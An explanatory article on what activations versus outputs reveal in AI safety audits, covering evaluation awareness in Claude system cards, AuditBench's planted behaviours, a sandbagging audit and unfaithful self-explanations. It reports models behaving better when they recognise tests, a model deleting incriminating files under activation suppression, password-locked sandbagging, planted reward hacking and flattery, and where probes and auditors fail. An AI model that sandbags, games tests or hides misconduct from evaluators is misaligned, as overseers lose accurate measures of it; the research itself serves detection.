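When a model's outputs suggest one conclusion and its activations suggest another, researchers need some other way to find out which is right. In several studies, they could check both against a known hidden behaviour that someone had deliberately trained into the model. Researchers have no such known answer for an ordinary released model, so a disagreement about it may remain unresolved.

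### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

For the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, Anthropic's September 2025 report on its testing of the new model, researchers gave the model 100 invented situations in which it could act unethically, for example by deleting files that revealed its own misconduct. The model did nothing wrong in any of them, but in over 80% of its responses it wrote that the situation might be a test. The model might have behaved well because it recognised the tests, and more tests of the same kind could not have shown whether this was so.

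The researchers therefore suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested and measured its behaviour again. Some of these representations were features from a sparse autoencoder, such as one labelled "fake or suspicious content". Others were contrastive vectors, which come from pairs of statements. One statement might be that the assistant is undergoing testing, and the other that it is having a conversation with a user. If the activations are h_test for the first and h_chat for the second, the vector and the suppressed activations are

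v = h_test − h_chat

h_new = h − kv

where k sets the strength of the intervention.

| Test | Responses that mentioned a test | Misaligned actions before suppression | Misaligned actions after suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 5% for most vectors, 8% to 9% at most |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

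Any strong disturbance might make a model behave badly, so the researchers also pushed the activations along ten random features. This reduced comments about testing by a smaller amount and caused no misaligned actions. The random features are a good control for the features under study, which were the same size, but a weaker one for the contrastive vectors, which varied in size.

The number of prompts also limits what the results can show. Zero failures in 100 prompts are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, so 8 or 9 failures probably reflect a real change, although this was the highest result among several vectors. Zero failures in 50 prompts are compatible with a rate of up to about 6%, so one or two failures in the sabotage test could be chance.

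In one of the invented situations, the model could delete incriminating files while logging was switched off. It normally refused and did not mention a test. When the researchers suppressed the testing vector, it deleted the files. Anthropic regards this as suggestive evidence that the model had recognised the test without mentioning it in writing. However, the model wrote no reasoning about the deletion, which is unusual when it misbehaves without intervention, so suppressing the vector may have impaired its thinking.

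Suppression can also push a model past its ordinary state into one that it never reaches in use. Network T gives wrong answers when its hidden unit g detects a test. Subtracting 1 from g during a test changes it from 1 to 0 and restores the right answer, but subtracting 1 outside a test changes it from 0 to −1 and makes every total 3 too high. The 8% to 9% is not an estimate of how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave when it believed a situation was real.

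To see whether the features matter without intervention, the researchers took ten responses from an earlier version of the model for each of the 100 prompts, because the final version's responses mentioned tests too often for this analysis. Among responses that did not mention a test, the features' activations were slightly better than chance at predicting which ones were misaligned, but they explained only a small part of the variation.

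Suppression also raised the earlier version's rate of misaligned actions more than the final version's, in some cases above the older Claude Sonnet 4's rate of about 11%. During training, the "fake or suspicious content" feature had become more active on these prompts. Anthropic concludes that some of the improvement over training probably came from recognising tests, but that the model also improved in ways that did not depend on this.

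These results do not imply that the model is scheming, because recognising a test might simply make the model more likely to apply its ethical principles. The vectors might also mix a representation of testing with one of ethical behaviour, in which case suppressing them would weaken both. Anthropic considers this second explanation less likely, because the paired statements do not mention good or bad behaviour, but cannot rule it out.

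The model's behaviour in a realistic, high-stakes situation that it does not take for a test was not observed. Outputs under suppression are a substitute for that behaviour. They showed that the clean score depended partly on the model recognising tests, which the original outputs could not show, but they did not show what the model would score without recognising them.

### The same test on later models

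Anthropic repeated the suppression test on Claude Opus 4.5, and then on several models released in 2026. For Claude Opus 4.6, suppression modestly increased misuse and cooperation with harmful system prompts, and had little effect on other measures. Anthropic suggested that the model might assist with misuse more often in real deployment than in tests. Alternatively, checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also make this check on real requests.

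The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that it should not be hard to find out which explanation is right. One way would be to measure the same representations on real misuse attempts. The results would support the second explanation if the representations are as active there as in tests, and the first if they are inactive and the model refuses less often.

According to thezvi, suppression also reduced what the model wrote about being tested, but may not have had much effect on its unwritten awareness. This makes the small changes in behaviour harder to interpret, because unchanged behaviour does not show that recognition is irrelevant if the model still recognises the test. Researchers need to confirm that the intervention removed the recognition as well as the comments about it.

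For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic separately measured the model's unwritten awareness of being evaluated before repeating the suppression test. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the model's system card, reports a similar outcome. Under suppression, the model cooperated more with human misuse and harmful system prompts, while deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. It still scored better than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without suppression.

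The notes suggest that the model's behaviour in scenarios with no measured awareness better predicts its behaviour in use. This is reasonable only if the measurement rarely misses awareness. The scenarios in which a model is unaware may also differ in other ways, for example by giving it less incentive to misbehave.

Anthropic found a slightly larger effect on deception and important omissions in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models, but still called it modest. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use. The model also mentioned testing much more often than earlier models did. The effects on behaviour were again modest, but Anthropic considers the trend worth watching.

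Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the two models Anthropic released in November 2026 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an intermediate card, argues that such assessments underestimate evaluation awareness. It also points out that the evaluators come largely from the same model family as the model under test, so they may agree because they share assumptions. The same concern applies to the suppression tests wherever another Claude model judges whether behaviour has become worse, because intervening on the tested model's internals does not make the judge's score independent.

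### Planted behaviours and the tools that find them

In an auditing game, one group trains a hidden behaviour into a model and another tries to find it. The organisers know the behaviour, so they can check the answers. In a game run by Marks and colleagues in 2025, three of four teams detected a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means seeking a high score in unintended ways. But human teams are expensive, and they cannot play the same game again once they know the answer.

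Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with a language-model agent. They trained 14 behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and inventing citations about AI safety. They trained each behaviour in two ways, using either conversations that demonstrated it or invented documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. In tests, all 56 still showed their behaviours more strongly than the original model.

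The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

| Added tool | What the agent received | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary conversations | 35.5% |
| Assisted text completion | Continuations of many raw texts | 58.0% |
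| Assisted user sampling | Messages the model wrote in the user's role | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | Answers that began with words chosen in advance | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | Answers after a push towards "honest" activations | 22.3% |

The best three tools used only outputs. In each, a second language model generated varied prompts for the agent. Without these prompts, the same three methods succeeded in 34.5% to 35.0% of cases, no better than ordinary conversation. The benefit came from trying many prompts, which the agent rarely did alone. In two-thirds of the runs where unassisted text completion was available, the agent never used it.

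Tools that used activations helped with some models. On models trained with documents and the weaker training against confession, the agent's average success rate was 46.9% with these tools and 40.2% with conversation alone. On models with the stronger training against confession, the tools lowered success by about 4 percentage points. This drop does not establish that activations contain less information than outputs, since the agent could fail to use a tool well. For example, in a model that cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results, sparse autoencoder features pointed to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

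Two of the planted behaviours had opposite results. In one, the model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. In the version trained on documents, the agent found this bias in 1 run out of 16 using conversation alone. It found the bias in 8 runs when it also had a sparse autoencoder, which surfaced features related to AI governance and criticism of government. The missing observable was what the model writes about particular laws, and the agent used the internal evidence to work out where to look. With assisted prefilling, it found the bias in 15 runs out of 16.

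The other model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. None of the tools that used activations helped. When the agent had the model write messages as a user, many of the users it imagined claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had been trained. Several of the internal tools recorded activations on only 50 general prompts, which probably included few or no messages from Anthropic researchers, so the relevant activations may never have occurred.

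Under honesty steering, models often admitted to misbehaviour that nobody had trained into them, and the agent wasted time investigating it. A confession obtained by changing activations is still an output produced under unusual conditions, so it needs to be confirmed in ordinary use.

The benchmark may overstate how well internal methods work, because narrow training of this kind can leave unusually clear traces in the activations. It also does not penalise false alarms. An agent that makes nine wrong guesses and one right one succeeds, but a developer would have to investigate all ten.

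### The sandbagging audit

Sandbagging means hiding a capability during evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners tested ways of detecting it in an audit that also penalised false alarms (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). A red team trained five models, two that underperformed on certain evaluations and three that were harmless. A blue team had to distinguish the underperforming models from the harmless ones.

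The organisers knew which two models were sandbagging because those models had password locks, which made them perform badly unless the prompt contained a particular password. The red team had to show that the password raised the score by at least 10 percentage points on some evaluation and gave no help with the task. The blue team did not have the passwords.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to study transcripts, try different prompts and use linear probes for deception. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly classifying all three harmless models as sandbagging. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. It then identified the sandbagging model it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly. The team would have got the same score by classifying all five models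 as sandbagging, and three out of five by classifying them all as harmless.

The outputs misled the blue team in both directions, because a sandbagging model can look like a genuinely weaker one, and the red team had given some models odd but harmless habits that looked suspicious. The probes did better, correctly indicating deception in one of the sandbagging models across many evaluation tasks. But they also raised false alarms on harmless models, and the blue team found the readings difficult to interpret and trust.

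A probe's false-alarm rate on one model may not hold for another. Suppose a tester sets the threshold so that 1% of ordinary responses exceed it. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the threshold is about 2.33 standard deviations above the average. If a harmless habit raises all of another model's scores by 2 standard deviations, about 37% of that model's responses will exceed the same threshold. The low false-alarm rates that developers report for deception probes therefore apply only to the kinds of response they tested. The audit lacked probe readings from models known to be honest that had similar habits.

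Training gave the clearest evidence of sandbagging. The blue team trained each model on correct answers to evaluation questions and then tested it again. A single example restored the sandbagging models to full performance. But the scores of harmless models sometimes rose too, perhaps because the example taught them the expected format. Taylor and colleagues recommend such training before an evaluation to remove possible sandbagging, since evaluators can use it without knowing whether a model is sandbagging.

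The audit covered few models and one blue team, so it gives no reliable detection rate. The red team also trained the models directly to sandbag, as a malicious developer might. Models that came to sandbag on their own might be harder to detect, or easier if, for example, they wrote about it in their reasoning. After the audit, Taylor and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders and other probes showed promise for detecting sandbagging, but by then they knew which models were doing it.

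### What a model writes about its own arithmetic

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can also disagree with its activations. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. The model said it added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. The attribution graph for this sum instead has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the total. Both methods give 95, so the answer alone does not show which one the model used.

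The two feature changes that Ameisen and colleagues made for this sum also do not show whether the model carries the 1 or estimates the size of the answer separately, because both methods would produce the same results. The evidence against carrying comes from the structure of the graph. A more decisive test would block the path for the last digit. If the model carried the 1, the tens digit should fall from 9 to 8, whereas a separate estimate should stay close to 95.

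The internal account of how the model adds is better supported than the model's own explanation, because it comes from the computation itself. The model learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and nothing in that training required its explanation to match its own method. The behavioural evidence did not include the model's activations during the addition.

### Internal signs of a broader change

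Internal evidence can also help explain a change that first appears in outputs. Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated topics, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Persona features control emergent misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI used sparse autoencoders to find features that correspond to misaligned characters. They could strengthen or weaken the misbehaviour by changing these features, and could use one of them to predict which models would misbehave.

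The internal and output evidence agreed in this case. Tests limited to the subject of the training examples would have missed the wider problem, which appeared in the model's answers on other subjects. A feature that becomes more active after training can give a developer reason to test those subjects, but the developer needs the answers to judge how badly the model behaves.

### Which evidence was right

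Most of the clear verdicts come from models with planted behaviours. The table sorts the main cases by which kind of evidence proved right.

| Verdict | Case | How the truth was known | Missing observable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internals right | The sandbagging model that the probes flagged | Its score with the password | The same score, which the blue team could not measure |
| Internals probably right | Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of its addition | Only from the attribution graph | Activations during the addition |
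| Outputs right | Favouritism towards Anthropic researchers | The training data | Activations on messages from such researchers |
| Outputs right | False confessions under honesty steering | The training data | Whether the confessed behaviour occurs without steering |
| Neither decisive | The harmless models in the sandbagging audit | The red team's records | Results for known honest models with similar habits |
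| Neither decisive | Claude models that recognise tests | Not known | Behaviour in realistic situations that the model does not take for tests |
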